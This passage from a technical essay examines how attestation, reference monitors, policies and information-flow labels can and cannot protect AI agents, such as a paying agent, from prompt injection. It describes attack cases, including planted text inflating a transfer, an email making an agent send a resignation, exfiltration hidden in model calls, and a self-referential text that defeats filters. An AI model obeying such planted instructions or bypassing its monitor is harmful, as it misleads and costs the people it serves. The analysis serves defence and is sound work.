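- Level 2 holds the agents and the model.

Code at level 2 can't access the memory of the levels above it, and agents have no network connection of their own. Agents must call tools and other agents through the orchestrator, which therefore serves as the reference monitor.

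Policies are lists of conditions on a call. They can restrict the server, the function, its arguments and the number of calls, or require the user's consent. Omega translates them into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. For the paying agent, a policy might say, in slightly simplified notation:

pay :- functionIs("transfer") ∧ isInList(payee, approved) ∧ le(amount, 10000) ∧ le(numCalls("transfer"), 1)

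Here "le" means "at most". None of Omega's conditions depends on where a value came from, so Omega can enforce the approved list but not a rule that treats trusted and untrusted sources differently.

#### What the report and the log cover

Attesting everything for every request would be slow. Bodea and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega therefore uses what they call differential attestation. It measures these parts once and stores the results. For each later request, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the final result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. It then signs these measurements together with the stored ones and the user's nonce.

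Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, an automated prover. They proved that, under their assumptions about the hardware and the network, if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega machine computed the reported result for the user's request. The proof doesn't cover whether the result is correct.

The report leaves out tool replies and messages from other agents. The log is more detailed, and the user receives the relevant part of it with the result. Bodea and colleagues write that the log links each output to its "context", but the entries they list are events such as launches, model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents and policy decisions. They don't mention the replies, so a bank couldn't count on finding the exchange rate in the log.

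In their sample program, a coordinator agent fetches market data from a tool, appends the reply directly to its context and runs the model again. Two rules restrict the coordinator to that one tool and to one other agent, an analyst. If the tool returned a false price, the coordinator could pass it to the analyst and return a false analysis to the user. Both rules would still hold, and the report would pass verification.

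Omega requires outside tools and agents to pass measurement before an agent uses them. It then assumes that they behave as measured and doesn't defend against a later compromise. As with other attested tools, the measurement doesn't cover what the tool itself reads.

#### Tests

Bodea and colleagues adapted the MCPSecBench benchmark to five kinds of attack, including stealing data and repeating a purchase. With the model GPT OSS 120B, 90 to 100 per cent of attacks of each kind succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. Because they had written a policy for each kind of attack, the result shows that the engine enforces its rules, but not that a company would have thought of the right rules beforehand.

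One of the attacks could be used against the paying agent. The user asks for a transfer of 125 dollars, and planted text tells the agent to add 1,000 to the amount. Omega's policy doesn't detect the wrong amount, but it requires the user to confirm the transfer, and the test counts this as a blocked attack. In practice, the user would have to notice the extra 1,000 dollars to stop the attack.

Stopping the attack also didn't always let the agent complete its task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99 per cent of prompts without planted text, 71 per cent with planted text, and 81 per cent with planted text and a policy. A small DeepSeek model's rate fell from 76 per cent to 18 per cent with planted text, and the policy raised it to only 27 per cent. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for a model call.

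The prototype lacked the privilege levels, and the tests ran without the measured start-up, so the tests provide no evidence about the isolation meant to keep an agent from tampering with its own monitor.

### AEGIS

Omega checks a call before it happens. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, instead attest what an agent has just done. Their system, AEGIS, is for shared research computers, where an agent runs with all of its user's permissions. Planted text in a shared data file could make the agent copy another project's data without breaking any access rule. AEGIS looks for actions that don't fit the job:

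1. Each job gets a profile of permitted behaviour. It sets limits on files, network addresses, tools, computing resources and the flow of data between projects. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive it from the job description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number.
2. Software in the operating system's kernel watches six kinds of request, including opening a file, connecting to an address and starting a program.
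3. Every second, AEGIS signs a bundle of evidence with the agent's accesses, the amounts of data it moved and a digest of its process state.
4. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile. Depending on the violation, it can slow the job down, withdraw access to files, suspend the job or end it.

The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert, because two hijacked agents could move data out this way.

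AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in three trials each, typically after half a second. By then the attacks had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little of a research dataset but enough for a password. In a separate controlled test, three conventional defences detected two of the four attacks and a fourth detected none. Detection depended heavily on the profile, since a version that checked only file paths missed every attack in the controlled tests. Without a list of known injection phrases, AEGIS missed an attack through a compromised tool, and an attacker could evade the list by rewording those phrases.

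The defence raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. Even if these actions were independent and typical, the rule of three used earlier would give an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the false-alarm rate per action. Li, Niu and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence, and they report no test against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

This approach suits data theft better than payments. AEGIS acts after a violation, and one forged transfer can do all the damage. More frequent reports speed up detection (to 50 milliseconds at ten reports a second), but they don't reverse the transfer. The six kinds of request would also look the same for a legitimate transfer and a forged one, because the agent connects to the same bank and sends about the same amount of encrypted data.

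The site that runs the computer also runs AEGIS, and Li, Niu and colleagues assume that the site's kernel, monitoring software and job scheduler are sound. A distant bank would need separate evidence that they are.

### Carrying labels between machines

A monitor on one machine can't see how another machine labelled its data. If the procurement agent's host is dishonest, it can send "the goods have arrived" with the label "trusted" even though the claim came from a stranger's web page.

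Fournet and Planul solved this problem for conventional programs in *Compiling Information-Flow Security to Minimal Trusted Computing Bases* (2011). The programmer labels each variable and states which machine runs each step. Their compiler splits the program between the machines and adds the signatures and encryption needed to protect each value according to its label.

Some steps have no suitable machine. In their example, a client applies for a loan but doesn't want to disclose private finances, and the bank doesn't want to disclose its lending criteria. Neither trusts the other's computer. The solution uses the TPM in the client's machine:

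1. The client's machine starts the loan program in isolation, and the TPM records the program's digest.
2. The program creates a pair of keys, and the TPM signs the public key together with the digest.
3. The bank checks the digest, encrypts its criteria so that only this program can read them, and signs them.
4. The program combines the criteria with the client's data and gives each side its own result.

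The program has to accept input from both sides, which is an endorsement, and release part of what it has learned. A counter in the TPM prevents the client from running the program repeatedly with invented finances to work out the bank's criteria.

Fournet and Planul prove that the compiler adds no new weaknesses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions and some conditions on the labels, for every attacker A′ on the distributed system there is an attacker A on the original program P such that

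outcome(P, A) ≈ outcome(compiled P, A′)

where ≈ means that no practical test can tell the outcomes apart. Any attack on the distributed version was therefore already possible in the original. A careless endorsement in the original remains careless after compilation.

The same idea could work for the three agents in the fake courier example. Each agent's monitor would compute the label ℓ of an outgoing message m from everything in the agent's context, and sign both:

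σ = Sign_s(m, ℓ)

The receiving monitor would accept ℓ only if the evidence for the key shows that it belongs to an approved monitor. The courier page's "untrusted" label would then reach the paying agent even if one of the hosts were dishonest, and a rule that requires trusted confirmation of delivery would block the payment. A label based only on the last sender would not be enough. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* labels each tool response with the trust domain it came from, but if that domain is the company's procurement server, the label would not show that the content came from a web page.

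The two sides also have to mean the same thing by "trusted". A supplier's monitor might follow its rules correctly and still apply that label to the supplier's own account of what it delivered.

### Wrong labels and wrong lists

Even a correct monitor depends on facts that someone else supplies. *Agenra* (2026) builds the core of its monitor from functions with machine-checked proofs, but its threat model includes failures that those proofs can't prevent. For example, a trusted retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote, and a compromised directory can return a wrong address even though the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.

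The approved list has the same weakness. If a thief persuades a clerk to add an account to R, the paying agent can send money to that account without violating the claim. The evidence identifies which list the monitor used, but the bank has to rely on the company to keep that list correct.

The model must not assign the labels, since planted text could cause it to mislabel its sources. In *MemLineage*, software attaches a marker to each item retrieved from memory. The gate reads these markers directly and ignores the model's report of which items it used.

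### Ways around the monitor

Santos-Grueiro's first assumption is complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action passes through the gate. If even one route bypasses the gate, the rest of the evidence can become irrelevant.

Agents that can run code are especially hard to confine. Jin and colleagues note that their unmeasured agent might exploit a flaw in the wrapper and run commands inside the enclave, bypassing the guardrail. They suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, with no executable code. This would block this attack but rule out many useful agents.

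Data can also leak through the agent's connection to its model. AEGIS warns that a hijacked agent can hide stolen data in its encrypted requests to an outside model, because the site has to permit those requests. Omega doesn't apply its policies to model calls, but its model runs inside the same protected machine. An agent that uses an outside model would need a rule for that connection too.

Putting the gate in front of the tool removes many of these routes. In further tests, Ding and colleagues tried six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool, executing an operation before validating it and inserting an extra step. Their full design blocked all six, while weaker versions blocked only some. The bank can put a gate there because it runs the transfer service. It can refuse any order that lacks a signature from an attested monitor, however the order reached it. It can't do the same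 for emails that the agent sends to strangers.

### Judging a policy from its hash

A policy digest, such as the one in a TRACE record, lets the bank recognise a policy it has already reviewed, but the digest alone doesn't show what the policy allows. Even a policy that permits every transfer has a valid digest, and an attested monitor will enforce it as written.

The bank could ask for the policy's text, but mistakes are easy to miss. One of Omega's published example policies is meant to stop an agent from buying a second guitar. As printed, it caps the number of calls to "but_item", but the tool is called "buy_item", so the agent could buy any number of guitars. This is probably a misprint in the paper, since the tested policies blocked the attack. But a company could make the same mistake in a real policy, and the digest would still match.

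A policy can also be free of mistakes and still be too loose. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares an agent under a monitor with a reference agent that follows a fixed plan under the same monitor. When it judges an agent insecure, this is mostly because an attacker can trigger a call that the monitor allows but the reference agent could never make. One of the monitors it studies withdraws certain tools once the agent has read untrusted text. If such a monitor withdrew the transfer tool, the paying agent couldn't pay, because it always reads the invoice first.

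*Tether* (2026) offers a way to check a policy without relying on a human reader. Let Π be the policy, S₀ the starting state and q a property that the bank cares about, such as "no transfer goes to an account outside R". The aim is to prove that

for every sequence of actions ā: q holds after exec_Π(S₀, ā)

A language model tries to write the proof, and a program called Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the model can't make a false proof pass. The bank could run Lean itself, or accept the signature of an auditor who had run it on the policy with that digest. Someone still has to choose q, and a proof about payees wouldn't reveal that the policy allows the agent to pay the same invoice twice.

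The approved list will change more often than the rules. If one digest covers both, adding a supplier changes the digest, and the bank has to repeat its review. The evidence can instead cover the rules and the public key that verifies the list, and the company can sign each new list with a version number. The monitor has to reject old versions, because otherwise someone could load last year's list to pay a supplier the company has since removed.

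Showing outsiders a policy of this kind is less risky than publishing a guardrail, because a thief who learns that the monitor checks account numbers against a list still has to get his account onto the list.

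## Is the gap inherent?

The bank can verify that a measured monitor limits what the paying agent does, but it can't verify that an invoice is genuine. Four arguments suggest that no future tool will change this. Some are much stronger than others, and even the sound ones don't rule out limiting the damage.

### New information has no reference value

An input worth fetching can't be measured in advance, because the agent fetches it to get information it doesn't already have. If the company had known last month what tonight's exchange rate would be, it could have written the rate into the system prompt, and the verifier would have had a digest to compare it with.

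This is right about exact digests, but it assumes that whatever is new to the agent is also new to the verifier. The bank watches exchange rates all day, so it can know tonight's rate even though the company's agent has to look it up.

The argument also depends on the verifier needing an exact value, when a range is often enough. If the bank accepts only rates from 0.93 to 0.95, a bill for 4,800 euros must come to between 4,464 and 4,560 francs. If the true rate is 0.94, a false one can cost the company at most 48 francs.

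A verifier can't usefully check an account number against a range, because the neighbouring numbers belong to other people. It can check the number against a list of known suppliers, but the list won't cover a new supplier's first invoice. The argument holds in full for cases like this, where the verifier doesn't have even a rough expectation of the input.

### The same text can be true or false

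Suppose the warehouse database reports "delivered". Either the goods are on the shelf, or a clerk has scanned an empty box. The database sends the same bytes x in both cases, and any check the system runs on them is a function f of those bytes:

x = x′ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Signatures, labels, attestation and even a perfect language model would therefore give the same result whether or not the goods had arrived. BIND's design accepts this limit by leaving the truth of primitive data to each application. The limit seems unavoidable, and it would apply equally to a paper ledger.

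The company can collect more data, because a fraud that leaves one record looking normal may show up in another. For example, an empty box weighs too little.

#### Asking several sources

Suppose the company asks three sources whether the goods have arrived and goes with the majority. If each source is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε² − 2ε³

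If three sources are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. But if all three rely on the same courier page, and that page is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong at least 2 per cent of the time, and adding more sources that rely on it won't help.

For exchange rates, the company can take the median of several feeds. A thief who controls one of three feeds can then move the result only between the rates that the two honest feeds report.

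Fraud also differs from random error because a thief chooses which sources to corrupt. The protection a vote gives depends on how many sources he would need to corrupt and how hard each one is to corrupt. A vote among web pages gives little protection, since one person can publish a hundred of them, but a vote among the warehouse, the carrier and the employee who placed the order gives much more.

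#### Asking the user over a trusted path

A person can also supply the missing fact. The company could have a clerk confirm each payment to a new account, but the agent must not control what the clerk sees, or planted text could lead it to display the supplier's name beside a thief's account number. The confirmation therefore needs a trusted path, a channel between the clerk and the monitor that the agent can't write to:

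1. The monitor fixes the account number and amount of the proposed transfer.
2. The clerk's phone displays these values, without any text from the agent.
3. If the clerk approves, the phone signs a digest of the transfer together with a fresh nonce.
4. The bank carries out only the transfer with that digest.

European payment rules already require something similar for many online payments, where the approval code must be specific to the amount and the payee.

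The trusted path guarantees that the clerk approves the transfer the bank will make, but not that the clerk knows whose account it is. If the clerk compares the account number on the phone with the one on the forged PDF, the two will match. The clerk's confirmation can catch the fraud only if it draws on another source, such as an older invoice or a call to the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

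### Complete protection makes an input useless

Noninterference, the strictest goal for information-flow labels, has an awkward consequence. Let t be the trusted inputs, u the untrusted ones and a(t, u) the agent's decision. Noninterference requires

a(t, u) = a(t, u′) for all u and u′

The decision then depends on t alone, so the agent could have made it without reading u. For example, an invoice that can't affect a payment can't harm it, but the agent also has no reason to open the invoice.

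*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off in CaMeL and FIDES. This trade-off largely explains why agents failed to complete some tasks with label checks on.

The logic is sound, but it applies to one decision at a time, and a payment involves several. The company can prevent the invoice from influencing who gets paid while letting it set the amount, up to the purchase order's limit. It can also let an input influence a decision without fully controlling it.

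### Measuring influence in bits

Suppose that untrusted text can affect a decision only through one value, and that code restricts this value to n possibilities. However long or persuasive the text is, it can then lead to at most n different decisions. With the trusted inputs held fixed,

I(text; decision) ≤ log₂ n

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that pass from the text to the decision. The bound grows quickly as the agent accepts freer answers:

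| What the text determines | Possible values | Maximum influence |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three approved payees | 3 | about 1.6 bits |
| A rate between 0.01 and 9.99 | 999 | about 10 bits |
| An 18-digit account number | 10¹⁸ | about 60 bits |
| 200 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 3,300 bits |

The last figure is 200 × log₂(100,000), or 200 × 16.6.

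Developers can easily undercount the information that a quarantined model's answers carry. If a planning model asks it sixty yes-or-no questions about an 18-digit account number, the answers can convey every digit, so the code also has to limit the number of questions. A failure to answer counts as a third value if the agent reacts to it, and so does a delay if the agent acts differently after waiting.

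The limit is part of the scaffold's code, so attestation covers it.

A small number of bits doesn't guarantee a small loss, however. A false "yes" about the delivery is one bit and costs the company 4,512 francs, and in a hospital one bit could decide whether a patient gets a drug. Meanwhile, 3,300 bits of free text in a payment reference are probably harmless until another agent reads them. Bits measure how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, and the company cares about the worst of them:

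worst loss = max over v of loss(v)

where v runs over the n values.

The main benefit of a small n is that a person can go through every outcome beforehand, which is impossible with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. With three approved payees, the worst case is that the wrong supplier gets the money, and that supplier would probably return it. If the company can't accept one of the outcomes, it can remove that option or require a second source for it.

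### Could a filter recognise harmful text?

If a filter could reliably pick out the documents that steer an agent off course, the company wouldn't need to limit the influence of honest documents. Two results from computer science suggest that a perfect filter is impossible.

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a certain number. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The text an agent reads can work rather like a program, because the agent can carry out the steps the text describes.

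In the 1980s Fred Cohen used a related argument to show that no program can detect every computer virus without error. His argument carries over at least to agents that follow the text they read and can run a copy of the filter that screens it. Suppose a filter F labels every text harmful or harmless. An attacker writes a text that tells the agent to run F on that same text, then send the supplier list to a stranger only if F labels it harmless. If F labels the text harmless, the agent sends the list, so F has missed an attack. If F labels it harmful, the agent does nothing, so F has raised a false alarm.

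Around 2011, researchers in language-theoretic security, including Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus, concluded from such results that developers should choose input formats simple enough for a small parser to check each input completely before other code uses it. They reasoned that any input is in effect a program for the software that reads it. English prose doesn't meet this standard, unlike a field for an 18-digit number.

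#### Why the problem isn't strictly undecidable

Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory. A language model has fixed weights and a limited context, so it can take only a finite number of texts as input. In principle, someone could run the model on each one and record the results.

Trying every input is infeasible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens. A cleverer method might avoid trying them one by one, but nobody has one that works for a large language model. An agent that can save files is closer to the idealised computer, because the files extend its memory, but a scaffold that stops it after 200 tool calls makes the problem finite again.

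Testing one particular text is far easier than testing every possible text. The company could run the agent on tonight's invoice in a sandbox, with a fake transfer tool, and see what it does. An attacker could try to defeat this test with text that takes effect only after a certain date, or only alongside another document. Even without such tricks, the company can't judge the result unless it knows what the agent should have done. For example, the test would show which account the agent would pay, but not whether that account belongs to the supplier.

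Undecidability is therefore the weakest of the four arguments. It rules out a filter that is right about every text and every agent, but the company could manage with one that catches most attacks, or one that rejects anything outside a simple format. A filter cannot protect the paying agent completely because it would still need the missing fact about the account, which no amount of computing would supply.

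### What the NCSC and OpenAI concluded

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which reaches a similar conclusion based on how language models work. It compares prompt injection, the planting of instructions, with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely, but a language model doesn't separate data from instructions, so David C considers it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated.

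A "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends using fixed controls outside the model to limit their actions. He also endorses reducing an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Taken literally, this rule would stop the paying agent, because no supplier has the right to order transfers from the company's account. He accepts this kind of result and advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

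His argument applies to current models. A future model might separate instructions from data internally, in which case the argument would no longer hold, but the model would still have to determine whether the account number in the data is correct.

OpenAI took much the same view that month. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection with online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that could try each attack on a simulated copy of the agent before committing to it. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and expected the risk to keep falling, but called deterministic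 guarantees challenging.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* presented the admission as casting doubt on the whole vision of agentic AI, which overstates the problem for agents whose worst possible action would do little harm or could be reversed.

By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on limiting damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks had come to resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. One example, written as a routine email about a company restructuring, claims that the assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. If a model tries to send out information from a conversation, ChatGPT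 therefore either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

A filter could in principle detect commands from their wording alone, but it can't tell from the email whether the assistant has that authorisation, because that depends on facts about the company.

The NCSC's later advice is also about containment. In May 2026 it joined agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand in issuing the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices may well not qualify. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August that warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model. The advice recommends sandboxes and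 human oversight for riskier uses, and formal guidance is still to come.

None of this reverses the position of December 2025. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". The lower attack rates of the newest models are also consistent with these views, since both organisations expected the risk to shrink but not disappear.

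### When the text is what the agent has to judge

Limits on actions give the least protection when the agent's job is to judge the untrusted text. Suppose a conference uses an agent to review papers. The agent has to read the whole paper, and its only output is a score. A flattering sentence in the paper could raise that score without the agent making a forbidden tool call.

Qu and colleagues propose a condition for such tasks, which they call judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the paper, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be a change to the paper that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it doesn't change the correct answer. An author might insert a claim that leading experts regard the paper as the best in its field. The condition is that for every such δ,

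J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the paper with the change made. Of the 11 defences that Qu and colleagues reviewed, none guarantees this, and six don't address it at all. CaMeL is in the second group, although they credit it with full protection against planted instructions, because it controls tool calls and not opinions.

#### Can anyone verify the condition?

A tester can show that an agent violates the condition by adding a plainly empty sentence of praise to a paper and showing that the score moves. Because model outputs are sampled at random, the tester has to compare averages over many runs. If scores for the same paper vary with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a shift of 0.2 points takes roughly 400 runs of each version.

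Showing that an agent satisfies the condition is much harder, because the condition covers every irrelevant change and a thousand successful tests check only a thousand of them. The tester also has to know which changes are irrelevant. That depends on the correct score, which is what the conference wanted the agent to provide. For example, a sentence saying that three hospitals have adopted the method could be empty promotion or useful evidence.

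The definition is also unclear about lies. Suppose an author adds a table of invented results to a paper. If "the correct answer" means the paper's real merit, the table is irrelevant and the agent must ignore it, but no reader could recognize a well-made fake from the text. If it means the best judgement one could reach from the text, the table is relevant and the condition allows it to raise the score.

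An agent can also pass without good judgement, since giving every paper six out of ten satisfies the equation exactly. The conference would need a second test, in which the score has to fall when someone introduces a real error into the paper.

Qu and colleagues anticipate the objections that the condition is too vague and too strong. They reply that it is an ideal to measure defences against, much as formal verification defines correctness for programs too large to verify yet. That is a fair defence of the definition as a research goal, but a remote party can't yet check whether a system meets it. Attestation could establish that a review came from the approved model and instructions, and it could cover the results of a published set of tests, but it couldn't establish that the condition holds.

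Stronger guarantees are possible if the agent judges many documents by different authors. Suppose the company gives each of ten delivery reports to a separate copy of the model, and code counts the verdicts. An altered report can then change only its own vote. If honest reports would have split seven to three in the supplier's favour, one altered report can make it six to four at worst. A conference can't protect its review of a paper by splitting it up this way, because the same author wrote every page.

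### Is this a fault of attestation?

A defender of attestation could reply that no identity check verifies the information its subject acts on. For example, a bank can check an employee's passport and authority to sign without learning that a letter on the employee's desk is forged. Attestation of ordinary software also leaves its inputs unchecked.

The gap is largely inherent. Attestation was designed to identify software, and it does so regardless of what the software reads. Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, and they call the gaps in agent identity structural. Their conclusion holds, but they attribute the problem to the randomness of models, and a completely deterministic agent would have the same gap.

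OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer limits the refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the agent's position. For the paying agent, sensible controls include a payment limit and a second signature for new accounts.

But the comparison with a clerk also makes agents look safer than they are. A clerk may remember a strange phone call from yesterday, but an agent that starts with an empty context won't. An attacker with access to the same model can rehearse an attack privately and repeatedly, as OpenAI's automated attacker did with its simulated agent. A clerk can also be held personally responsible, while an agent has no legal standing, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that controls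 designed for people don't always work for agents.

The largest difference may be that many agents can run the same model. Suppose a forged invoice has a 1 per cent chance of fooling any given clerk, and a thief sends it to a thousand companies. If the clerks judge independently, about ten companies lose money. If all thousand companies instead use the same model, and the invoice fools either every copy or none, the expected number of losses is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all thousand pay the thief on the same day. Real agents have different instructions and contexts, so their failures would be less strongly correlated. A bank that serves many of these companies should still want to know how many of them run the same model, and it can learn this from attestation that covers the weights.
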